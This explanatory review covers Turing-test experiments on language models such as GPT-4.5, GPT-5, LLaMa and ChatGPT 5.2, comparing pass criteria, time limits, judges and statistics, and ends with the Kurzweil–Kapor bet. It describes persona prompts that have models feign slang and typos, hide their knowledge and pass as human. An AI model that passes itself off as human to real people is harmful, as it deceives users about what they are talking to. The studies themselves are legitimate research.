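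When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many had only a gut feeling. Judges did relatively well when they paid attention to how partners handled questions, or when they took not knowing something as a sign of being human, though it used to give programs away.

Students asked more maths and logic questions than the online participants did, but they also did better with almost every other approach. Jones and Bergen suspect that shared background helped them, because one student could ask another about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus.

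### Fifteen minutes instead of five

To find out whether judges needed more than five minutes, Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which every game lasted 15 minutes. The 205 participants, recruited from Prolific, played 396 games and typically exchanged 22 messages in each conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Judges again did no better than chance against either LLM, and GPT-5's lead over the humans it competed against was of borderline statistical significance.

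Temtsin and colleagues note that GPT-5's margin was narrower than GPT-4.5's, and that the extra time and the change of model could each be a reason. LLaMa played in both studies, so its results allow a cleaner comparison. Among online participants, its win rate fell from 65% in the shorter games to 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance. Within the five-minute study, judges were also more accurate against LLaMa in longer games. Extra time may therefore help judges somewhat, but 15 minutes was not enough for them to identify either LLM reliably.

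### Tests that the machine failed

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result, first released in January 2025 and revised in August 2026. To follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible, they set no time limit and also ran games in which men imitated women. They excluded ten games, mostly because players had misunderstood their roles, which left 37 of each kind.

The researchers controlled the conditions more tightly than an online study can. The judge sat in one room with a laptop for each conversation, and the human players sat in another. Everyone practised beforehand with a dummy chatbot, and nobody played more than once. After deciding, the judge put a sticky note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other.

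The judges were right in 36 of 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo, but in only 16 of 37 when a man imitated a woman. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the abstract and the regression are consistent with the figures given here.) The machine therefore misled its judge in one game, compared with 21 for the men, and failed by any of the usual criteria. Games lasted 14 minutes on average with the machine and 24 with a man and a woman. Longer games were not significantly more or less likely to end in a correct verdict.

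OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo in late 2023, and the newer GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both came out before the revised paper. Temtsin and colleagues nevertheless say it is premature to claim that LLMs have passed the Turing test. They suggest that their result may apply to other LLMs because progress has become incremental. A single model from 2023 is weak evidence for this, especially since judges given 15 minutes could not reliably identify GPT-5.

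The prompt may also have hurt the model's performance. Temtsin and colleagues asked for formal language, whereas the successful personas used slang. They also told the model to pause before answering, as a person would. An LLM can't do this by itself, so unless the software added the pause, quick replies could have revealed that it was a machine. Because the studies differed in prompt, model and time allowed, their result doesn't contradict the three-party study.

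Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría obtained a similar result in a smaller test, which Temtsin and colleagues and Rahimov and colleagues both describe. Judges had seven minutes per game on WhatsApp and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of the ten games. Judges who guessed at random would do that well only about 1% of the time. But ten games are too few to tell whether the model would fool 5% of judges or 40%.

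Rahimov and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B under easy and hard conditions. This model has about a four-hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the LLaMa in the three-party study. In the easy version, judges chatted with one partner for two minutes and received a flat payment. In the hard version, judges had to pass a quiz on the instructions before chatting with two partners for five minutes. The judge and the human partner both earned a bonus if the judge was right.

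With a persona prompt, judges identified the model in 18 of 41 easy games (44%) and 22 of 31 hard ones (71%). Without a persona, their accuracy rose from 68% in easy games to 93% in hard ones. Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, the number of partners and the pay together, so the results don't show which change mattered most. The easy version had no human partners, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have scored perfectly. Even so, the same small model did much better or worse depending on the conditions.

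### A newer model in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail the test in Finnish. Developers have far less Finnish than English text for training models, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. The test, held in May 2026, had no time limit. Judges typed a question, saw a human's answer and the model's answer side by side, and guessed which was the human's. They did this at least three times before giving a final verdict, and games took 30 to 100 minutes.

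Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the criterion that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance. But the sample is small, so the true accuracy, excluding undecided verdicts, could be from about 35% to 68%.

Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, forgets details, dodges some questions and is sometimes unsure. This persona closely resembles those that Jones and Bergen had found by trial and error. Because the model supplied nearly all of the prompt, the experiment weakens the objection that the credit for a pass belongs to whoever wrote the prompt.

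The researchers added one instruction telling the model to match the length of the human's answer, so that judges could not use length as a clue. They acknowledge that this may have made the imitation easier.

Colloquial Finnish misled many judges. Sixteen of them took it as a sign of a human writer, in 23 assessments. Of these, 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In most of these cases the colloquial answer came from the model. Judges who looked for known weaknesses of LLMs were right more often than wrong, although they made only 24 such assessments.

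### Voices and familiar people

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested spoken conversation instead of typed messages. They had 28 volunteers record conversations, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds, with nine speech systems, including those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 397 people listened to these recordings and to others of humans talking to each other, and judged whether one of the speakers was human or a machine.

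None of the systems passed. In 2,968 judgments, listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real humans speaking English and 70% for real humans speaking Chinese. The best system just reached the 30% criterion, but Li and colleagues required 50%. The systems failed even though listeners couldn't ask questions and the researchers had removed recordings in which a system revealed what it was, both of which should have made passing easier.

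The systems' responses were nearly as coherent as human conversation. Judges identified them mainly by their sound, which had a mechanical rhythm, misplaced stress, little emotion and none of the "ums" and breaths of normal speech. Li and colleagues collected these judgments by September 2025, so the results may not hold for later systems.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made the text game harder in a different way, by having an LLM imitate one of the paper's authors in front of that author's friends and colleagues. The LLM could draw on ten years of the author's private messages.

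In ten rounds, judges chatted with the LLM and with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and they picked the LLM in seven. In another 20 rounds the real author took part, and judges picked the author over the LLM in 13. Neither result differs significantly from chance. But 20 rounds are too few to rule out that judges, who were right 65% of the time, could recognise the author. The experiment also covers only one person, who had an unusually large archive of messages. Wellyanto and colleagues mention a related test of written replies, in which imitations failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

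### Expert judges

None of these researchers recruited judges for their skill at recognising LLMs. Several asked judges how much they knew about AI, and found mixed evidence that this knowledge helped. In the website experiment of 2023, people who said they knew more about LLMs were somewhat more accurate, and accuracy improved with the number of games played. In the later studies by Jones and Bergen, neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent use of chatbots consistently helped. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. People's own ratings of their knowledge are a poor measure of skill, so these results can't show how well experts would do.

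Expertise in the subject of conversation can also help judges identify an LLM. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers in which an LLM handled climbing slang and facts fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

A proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is to run games to find the judges who are best at spotting machines, and then test the programs against those judges only. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. They also propose testing whether people can learn the few techniques that worked, such as jailbreaks.

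## How far does the verdict depend on the rules?

The tests described so far differ in their pass marks, time limits, judges and prompts, so a pass in one may not contradict a failure in another. Scoring a few published results by all three criteria can show how much the pass mark alone matters.

### Five results, three criteria

The table below shows Eugene Goostman's 2014 score and four results from Jones and Bergen's three-party games. Those four results combine students and online participants. GPT-5 played 15-minute games, and the other programs played five-minute games.

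The human-imitation criterion has no fixed threshold, so the table uses 56.8%, the rate at which men misled the judges in a study by Temtsin and colleagues (21 of 37 games).

| Program | Games won | Win rate | 30% criterion | Chance criterion (50%) | Human-imitation criterion (56.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman | 10 of 30 | 33.3% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 50 of 141 | 35.5% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
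| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 139 of 247 | 56.3% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-5 with persona | 89 of 150 | 59.3% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 185 of 254 | 72.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |

For each of the first three programs, two people can both be right about the data and still disagree about whether the program passed.

The verdicts in the last column are less certain than they look. LLaMa missed the threshold by two games. If one more of the 37 judges had caught the man, the threshold would have been 54.1% and LLaMa would have passed. If one fewer had caught him, it would have been 59.5% and GPT-5 would have failed. Temtsin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 28% to 59% for how often judges catch the man, so men might mislead judges 41% to 72% of the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored just above that range, while Goostman and GPT-4.5 without the persona scored below it.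 LLaMa and GPT-5 scored inside it, so either could pass or fail depending on how often men really mislead judges.

The threshold also comes from a different experiment, with other participants and no time limit. With a five-minute limit, men might mislead judges more or less often. The New Zealand results are evidence against the figure in *What Next?*, which assumes that men would mislead judges only 30% of the time, but 37 games are weak evidence for a new figure. Temtsin and colleagues prefer the men's score to 50% as a benchmark because it is closer to what Turing wrote. They say that their data give no statistical reason for this preference, since the men's score is itself compatible with guessing.

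*ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) further complicates the chance criterion by arguing that a machine does as well as a human if judges take it for human at least as often as they take real humans for human. In a three-party test, this threshold is 50%, because the human contestant loses every game that the machine wins. In a two-party test, judges assess each partner separately, so the threshold is the rate at which they took real humans for human. By this rule, GPT-4 failed the 2024 two-party test that Jones and Bergen counted as a pass, because judges took it for human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans.

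Giunti also defends the 30% criterion as a measure of how close a machine has come. He divides the machine's win rate by 50%, the rate it would need to match a human. Turing's 30% gives 0.6, which Giunti considers a sufficient "degree of humanness". But Turing's paper gives no reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7. On the same scale, ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s that won 23% of its five-minute games, scores 0.47, and few people would call it almost half human.

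### Why "no better than chance" is hard to prove

Under the chance criterion, a tester has to show that judges can't tell the machine from a person. Jones and Bergen pointed out in their 2023 paper that standard statistical tests are poorly suited to this. The usual test measures how surprising the results would be if the judges were guessing. Very surprising results are evidence that the judges can tell the difference. Unsurprising results may mean that the judges were guessing, or that there were too few games to detect that they weren't.

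In the Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2, for example, Segersven and Henttonen scored each of the 36 final verdicts as 1 if it was right, −1 if it was wrong and 0 if the judge was undecided, so guessing would average 0. The actual average was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.97. That gives a standard error of 0.16 (0.97 divided by the square root of 36) and a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. Judges who are right two times in three would average 0.33 (two-thirds minus one-third), which is inside the interval. The results are therefore compatible both with judges who guess and with judges who usually identify the machine. If the judges had been right 60% of the time, a study of this size would have had about a three-in-four chance of not detecting a difference from guessing.

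Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Such a rule makes it easier to pass in a small study. Goostman won 10 of its 30 games, which is not significantly different from 50% by the usual two-sided test (assuming that each judge had to choose between the two partners), so it would pass. GPT-4.5 without a persona had a slightly higher win rate but would fail, because it played 141 games, enough to show that its rate was below 50%.

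A better rule would set a margin beforehand. A tester could require, for example, that the whole 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy fall below 60%, and run enough games to make the interval narrow enough. If judges are guessing, about 100 games give an interval of 10 percentage points either side of 50%, and about 400 games give one of 5 points. LLaMa with its persona would meet this requirement in Jones and Bergen's combined data, where the interval runs from about 38% to 50%, but not among the students alone, where it runs from about 45% to 64%.

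A failure takes fewer games to establish than a pass, but people can overstate the evidence for it too. Restrepo Echavarría calculated that guessing judges would get exactly nine of his ten games right about 1% of the time, and concluded that ChatGPT-4 had less than a 1% chance of passing. Giunti objects that this confuses the probability of the result if judges guess with the probability that judges guess given the result. He also adds the other results that would have been at least as surprising (ten right, one right or none right), which raises the 1% figure to 2.1%. The result is still decent evidence that the judges did better than chance, though the model's true win rate could be anywhere from 1% to 44%.

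#### A weak program as a control

Judges who aren't paying attention will also do no better than chance, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. Jones and Bergen controlled for it by including ELIZA, which won 23% of its games. If all the judges had been guessing, it would have won about half.

LLaMa's result holds even on a pessimistic reading of ELIZA's 23%. If 46% of verdicts were blind guesses and the attentive judges always recognised ELIZA, ELIZA would win half of the guessed games, which is 23% of all games. If the attentive judges had also recognised LLaMa every time, LLaMa would have scored 23% too. It scored 56%, so on these assumptions the attentive judges chose LLaMa over the human about six times in ten.

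Identifying a very weak program only shows that judges can notice a very large difference, so it helps that Jones and Bergen also included a modern model, GPT-4o without a persona. Judges identified it as a machine in 79% of games. The Finnish study had no weak program, so we can't tell from its results how large a difference its judges would have noticed.

#### Scores above 50%

A win rate well above 50% avoids the problem of proving an absence. GPT-4.5, for example, won 185 of 254 games, which neither guessing nor a small sample can explain.

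Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine can at best equal humans in a Turing test, so a score above 50% means the experiment was flawed. This argument has some logic. A judge who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time, so the model was distinguishable from the humans, even though the judges drew the wrong conclusion from the difference.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge the point but reply that real people also differ in how human they seem to strangers. If two people played each other, one might well win most games because of their personality or way of writing. This reply is convincing for Turing's test, because Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man, and a higher error rate also meets that standard. But a 73% win rate doesn't show that the model writes the way people do.

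#### Differences that judges miss

Even a true 50% would not show whether there was no difference or the judges missed it. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations in a study that used written answers instead of live chat. Each of 3,824 judges read a short story about a situation such as a lie or a misunderstanding, then two correct answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half of the judges had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's.

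The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. The human judges did better than chance against both models, but much worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same task, it identified its own answers far more reliably than people did. So the answers still contained plenty of evidence of who had written them, and people missed most of it. The classifier's task was easy, though, because nobody had told the models to imitate a human. A persona prompt that asks for typing errors would remove one of its most useful features.

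The wording of the question also made a difference. On a sensitivity scale where guessing scores 0, people judging the same pairs of answers scored 0.77 against GPT-5 when they had to pick the AI's answer and only 0.27 when they had to pick the human's. Three-party tests usually ask which partner is human. If the effect holds in live conversation, asking "Which one is the machine?" instead would by itself lower the machine's score.

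In the Finnish study, the judges' average score was near zero, the level expected from chance, but their accuracy varied with the clues they used. When they relied on language, such as slang or grammar, they were wrong significantly more often than right, averaging −0.35 over 58 assessments. When they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, they averaged 0.14 over 73 assessments. The judges responded to real differences between the model and the humans, but the helpful and misleading clues roughly cancelled out.

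### How long should a game last?

Critics of the five-minute limit, including Wellyanto and colleagues, point out that it comes only from Turing's forecast. Temtsin and colleagues add that people under time pressure use simpler strategies, and that a chatbot could use up the clock with long replies, leaving the judge time for fewer questions. When they let judges decide how long to play, only four games ended within five minutes. For scheduling purposes, they advise researchers to set aside about 23 minutes for a game against a machine and 44 for one between a man and a woman, but they don't propose these times as cut-offs. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus complains that fooling people briefly "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours".

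Giunti defends the time limit. He agrees that ideally the judge should decide when to stop, but thinks a test without any limit is hard to organise. Restrepo Echavarría had dismissed any test shorter than five minutes as not serious. Giunti replies that Turing's five minutes were a maximum, and that Restrepo Echavarría gave no argument for treating them as a minimum. But he rejects the two-minute games of "Human or Not?", because nobody could ask a complex question or pursue a topic in two minutes with messages limited to 100 characters.

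The best evidence for the defenders is that LLaMa and GPT-5 still passed by the chance criterion when Jones and Bergen tripled the time. Temtsin and colleagues also found no significant link between a game's length and the judge's accuracy, but this doesn't show what effect a time limit has. Judges stopped when they felt ready, so the easy games may have been the short ones, and they made only one mistake against the machine, so there was almost no variation in accuracy to explain. Rahimov and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that longer conversations help judges, which its analysis does not support.

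The length of a game is also a poor measure of how much a judge learns. The Finnish games lasted at least half an hour, but the typical judge saw answers to only five questions, partly because the players were also answering someone else's questions. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, judges typically sent each partner about 11 messages. A tester who wants to give judges a fair chance should therefore report the number of exchanges as well as the time. None of these experiments tested a model over hours of continuous questioning, so Marcus's prediction about that remains open. Jones and Bergen agree that games of an hour or more might be harder.

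In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Jones and Bergen's study, one reader said that nobody should announce a pass until a model had succeeded in a much stricter test. The reader had tried the online version and identified the human in two questions, by asking how many words the question contained. The human correctly said nine, while the machine said eight and stuck to that answer when challenged. Another reader then quoted Turing's forecast, which was about an "average interrogator" with five minutes to ask questions. The first reader conceded that the models had passed, but still thought the stricter test was a better sign of AGI. The two readers had disagreed about which test the name "Turing test" referred to, not about what the models could do.

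### Lay or expert judges?

Marcus calls the Turing test a measure of human gullibility, and Rahimov and colleagues want judges with experience of detecting LLMs. Zhao and colleagues' findings give them some support, since untrained people missed much of the available evidence. Defenders usually reply that Turing himself wanted ordinary judges, and that familiarity with LLMs did not consistently help judges in Jones and Bergen's three-party studies.

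That second argument is weaker than it sounds, because using a chatbot every day is different from practice at detecting one. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found that familiarity had a small effect. People who used chatbots more often were better at identifying GPT-5's answer, though no better at identifying the human's. They had noticed that GPT-5 used dense punctuation and made few typing errors. Other judges still treated length as a sign of AI, a cue that had worked for GPT-4 but no longer did for GPT-5.

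Expertise of this kind goes out of date quickly. Segersven and Henttonen note that in earlier imitation games with only human players, language was the most reliable clue to who was an outsider. In their own study, it misled fluent judges, whose knowledge of LLMs was out of date. An expert judge therefore needs recent practice with the kind of model being tested, which a tester could check by measuring the judge's accuracy in trial games.

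Whether to use experts depends on the claim. Ordinary judges are right for testing whether a model could deceive the public, or whether Turing's forecast came true. Someone who claims that a model is indistinguishable from a person needs to try the best judges available. But the allowed methods of detection have to be limited. If any method counted, a classifier that measures punctuation could fail a machine for reasons unrelated to thinking, and Turing designed his game to exclude such clues.

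### Should judges have something at stake?

Rahimov and colleagues criticise Jones and Bergen's study for offering no bonus for correct verdicts and for not using a quiz to check that participants understood their role. They also point out that conversations in their own stricter test had about 14 messages, compared with about eight in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, their May 2025 paper, contains the most direct evidence that conditions can change a verdict. With a persona prompt, Llama 3.2 1B passed for human in 56% of the easy games, which meets both the 30% criterion and the chance criterion. In the hard games it did so only 29% of the time, which fails every criterion. Given the counts, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

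We can't tell from the experiment how much of this was due to money, because the judges who could double their pay by being right also had a quiz, more time and a human to compare the machine with. The human foil earned the same bonus if the judge was right, so the two were working together against the machine. This follows Turing's design closely, since the woman in his game also tries to help the judge.

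A bonus for accuracy may not matter much. The judges in New Zealand earned none but still identified GPT-4-Turbo almost every time. Rahimov and colleagues themselves warn that payment may have encouraged some people to guess strategically instead of making a real effort. A cleaner experiment would offer the bonus to half the judges, chosen at random, and keep everything else the same. Until someone does that, the lack of a bonus is a reasonable complaint about Jones and Bergen's design, but not a reason to dismiss their results, because their judges identified ELIZA and GPT-4o often enough to show that most were trying.

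### Is a persona prompt a trick or part of the machine?

Marcus thinks the persona prompt makes the result little better than Goostman's. He notes that without it a current model lost to ELIZA, and concludes that success is still "in no small part about the tricks". The gap was only about two percentage points and could easily be due to chance, but a modern model should have done far better. Rahimov and colleagues similarly say that the invented backstories, slang and deliberate delays in "Human or Not?" turned it into a test of deception strategies.

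Jones and Bergen reply that developers could train a model to behave this way without any prompt, and that nobody would draw a different conclusion from the result. This is a good argument against treating the prompt as separate from the machine. They also argue that superficial tricks can make a model fail but can't be enough for it to succeed, because in a three-party test it must seem more human than the real person beside it. This second claim is too strong, because judges most often explained their verdicts by writing style, and a model that writes casually can beat a careful human writer on style alone if judges expect humans to write casually.

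Segersven and Henttonen describe the prompt as a constitutive part of the model's performance, so what passes or fails is always a model together with its instructions. A model that passes with one prompt is therefore capable of passing, but a model that fails with one prompt might still pass with another. For this reason, Giunti objects to Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. Restrepo Echavarría reported trying other prompts without much improvement, but not in a systematic experiment.

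A different risk of trying dozens of prompts is that the best score will be partly luck. Jones and Bergen avoided this in the three-party study by choosing the persona in an exploratory round, then testing it in new games with new participants. If the 73% had been luck, the win rate should have dropped in one of the two groups, but it was high in both.

Goostman's persona and GPT-4.5's both give the judge a reason to excuse ignorance. Goostman's replies were largely canned, so its persona had to excuse a program that usually couldn't answer unexpected questions. An LLM usually can answer them, but its persona is mostly an instruction to hide how much it knows. Turing expected a machine to hide its abilities, since the one he describes makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

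### Which disagreements come from the rules?

The 2014 dispute over Goostman was partly about the pass mark, as is any argument over GPT-4.5 without a persona. No further experiment could settle whether 35% is enough. The verdict on LLaMa and GPT-5 under the human-imitation criterion is also uncertain, but more games would help, because nobody has measured the men's score precisely or under the conditions in which those models played.

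The pass mark can't explain the sharpest disagreement, between GPT-4.5's 73% in California and online and GPT-4-Turbo's 3% in New Zealand, because GPT-4.5 passes by all three criteria and GPT-4-Turbo fails by all three. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits produced the earlier passes, but the other evidence suggests that the model and its prompt mattered more. Restrepo Echavarría's judges had only seven minutes, yet they identified ChatGPT-4 about as reliably as the New Zealand judges who had no time limit. GPT-4o without a persona also did very badly in five-minute games. In Finland, by contrast, ChatGPT 5.2 had a suitable persona and no time limit, and its judges were right about half the time, though there were too few games to be sure.

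The experiment with Llama 3.2 1B showed that conditions matter for some models. But that model is tiny, and the harder rules may have exposed weaknesses that GPT-5 doesn't have. A fairly simple way to separate the explanations would be to repeat the New Zealand test, including the games between men and women, with a recent model and a persona that has already succeeded elsewhere. If judges still identified the machine almost every time, the time limit or the setting would probably explain the earlier passes. If they no longer could, the 36 correct verdicts out of 37 would be mainly due to GPT-4-Turbo and the prompt it was given.

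## What did Kurzweil predict about early claims, and was he right?

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected people to disagree about when a machine had passed the Turing test, and he said so in print in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He reprinted the passage, from page 295, in an essay nine years later (Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*). It makes three claims:

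- Definitions of the test "will vary from person to person", so capable machines won't arrive on a single day. There will instead be a period in which people announce passes.
- Knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", will invariably debunk the early announcements.
- By the time there is a broad consensus that a machine has passed, "the actual threshold will have long since been achieved".

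Kurzweil had already predicted when a machine would actually pass the test, though the passage gives no date. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he expected it in the first half of the 21st century, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he settled on 2029. Most AI researchers thought this was much too early, though Kurzweil's accounts of their views vary. In 2014 he recalled that experts at a Stanford conference held after the 1999 book had expected it to take hundreds of years, if it happened at all. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) he said their average estimate was a hundred years. By 2006, according to his essay, experts at a Dartmouth College conference expected it to take 25 to 50 years.

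### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's website for long-term predictions. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*). The winning charity may receive much more than $20,000, because the Long Now Foundation invests the stakes and adds half of the growth to the prize (Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*).

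In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a computer can't have human experiences because it has no body, senses, feelings or awareness. A smart, determined judge could therefore expose it by asking about such experiences. He granted that a machine might get a perfect score on a school admissions test or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts.

Kapor also doubted that a machine could learn what it needed to know largely by reading, as Kurzweil expected. He argued that most human knowledge, especially about physical and emotional experience, is tacit, so people never write it down. A machine that had read everything would be an "idiot savant", and a judge would notice. He added that AI researchers had a record of excessive optimism. In the 1980s, for example, investors put large sums into expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists, and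 lost their money when the programs could handle only narrow subjects.

Kurzweil argued that both the hardware and the software would be ready in time. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020. For the software, he expected scientists to work out how each region of the brain operates and then copy it. He thought that within 20 to 25 years they would be able to send scanners the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. The resulting machine would educate itself by reading all human literature and millions of websites. He agreed with Kapor that responding well to emotion was the hardest part, but thought engineers could reproduce it like the brain's other functions.

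Events have not closely followed either man's argument. Nobody has built the scanners, and developers made LLMs without first copying the brain region by region. But LLMs did acquire their abilities mainly from text, as Kurzweil expected of his machine, and that text included much that Kapor thought no book contained. That would explain why questions about human experiences helped judges so little in Jones and Bergen's three-party study. However, Kapor had in mind a more determined judge, and he could point to the test among rock climbers, in which an LLM could not talk convincingly about fear.

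### The rules of the bet

Kurzweil and Kapor took months to agree on the rules, which they published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). They even had to define "human" and "computer". Judges and foils must not have brain implants, think with the help of an external computer, or have genetic enhancements beyond what existed in 2001. The computer may simulate biological neurons but must not contain any.

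A committee of three chooses the judges and foils and writes the detailed procedures. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or send someone else, and together they choose a third member whose views fall between theirs. Any of the three can call a test session before 2029 by paying for it, and the final session is in 2029.

Each session consists of at least three trials. In each trial, three judges use instant messages to interview four candidates: the computer and three humans the judges don't know. Each interview lasts two hours, so each judge interviews for eight hours and a trial includes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent a life history. By comparison, judges in Jones and Bergen's longest games had 15 minutes to divide between two partners.

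After the interviews, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- **Human determination:** Each judge labels every candidate as human or machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
- **Rank order:** Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

A computer can fool enough judges and still rank too low to pass. Suppose each judge labels one candidate as the machine and ranks that candidate 1.

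| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Here Judge 1 mistakes Foil A for the computer and Judge 2 mistakes Foil B for it, so the computer has fooled two judges. But its median rank matches only Foil A's, so it fails the ranking.

The reverse can happen if judges are so suspicious that they label several candidates as machines. Suppose two judges label the computer, Foil A and Foil B as machines but rank the computer above both foils. The computer fooled at most one judge, so it fails human determination, but it passes the ranking. This would be impossible if each judge could label only one candidate as the machine and had to rank that candidate last. A computer that two judges labeled as the machine would then have a median rank of 1, the lowest,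 and every foil's median would be at least 2.

Even a computer that imitated humans perfectly could fail by bad luck. If judges couldn't tell it from the foils, they would effectively rank the four candidates at random. If each judge labelled one candidate as the machine, each would have a three-in-four chance of picking a foil, so the computer would fool at least two judges in about 84% of trials. It would meet the ranking condition in only about 56% of trials. That condition amounts to finishing in the top half of the field, which has a 50% chance, and counting ties in the computer's favour raises the chance slightly.

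The rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer must pass. A perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one trial in three, a 59% chance of passing at least two, and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee would have to choose a standard, presumably with Kurzweil's and Kapor's representatives on opposite sides. Kurzweil can reduce the risk of bad luck by paying for earlier sessions, though the Long Now Foundation need not hold more than two before the final one. If the standard were two trials in three, a perfect imitator would have a 93% chance of passing at least one of three sessions.

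### Kurzweil and Goostman

When the University of Reading announced in June 2014 that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, people around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet 15 years early. He told them he hadn't won, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). In his essay, he called the announcement premature. Like other critics, he objected to the persona, and he thought a program could easily fool naive judges for five minutes.

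Kurzweil himself had questioned Goostman, and he wrote that he had seen better chatbots. In the transcript he published, he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he put in two and then added two more. Goostman answered "Not too many" and claimed to have forgotten the exact number. When he later asked about three boxes with two marbles in each, it used the same words. He told it that he lived in the capital of the United States, and it later complained twice that he hadn't told it where he lived. Asked how old it was when it started wearing glasses, it replied "No I was not!"

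Accepting Reading's verdict would have made Kurzweil's best-known forecast look right, so his refusal counts in favour of his honesty. But he gave up less than it might seem, because he could not have collected the money. Goostman had not faced two-hour interviews or anything else the bet required, and Kapor would not have conceded. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the Reading test was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all" (*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014)).

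### Where the bet stands

The bet still appears to be open. Neither Kapor nor the Long Now Foundation seems to have commented publicly on the LLM results of 2025 and 2026. Those results can't settle the bet, because none of the researchers used its rules.

Kurzweil doesn't seem to have said whether he accepts those results either, but he has kept to his date. In June 2024 he told Science Friday that he saw no reason to change his forecast for the test, although he thought a machine would probably pass sooner. In September 2026 he was still predicting a breakthrough around 2029, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on itmania.hu. Two months later, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine, but he did not mention the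 test or the bet.

Forecasters have favoured Kurzweil by very different margins. In October 2025, the 525 people who had answered Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put his chance at 85%. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. That November, a listing under another Manifold market, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, showed two similar markets at 52% and 55%.

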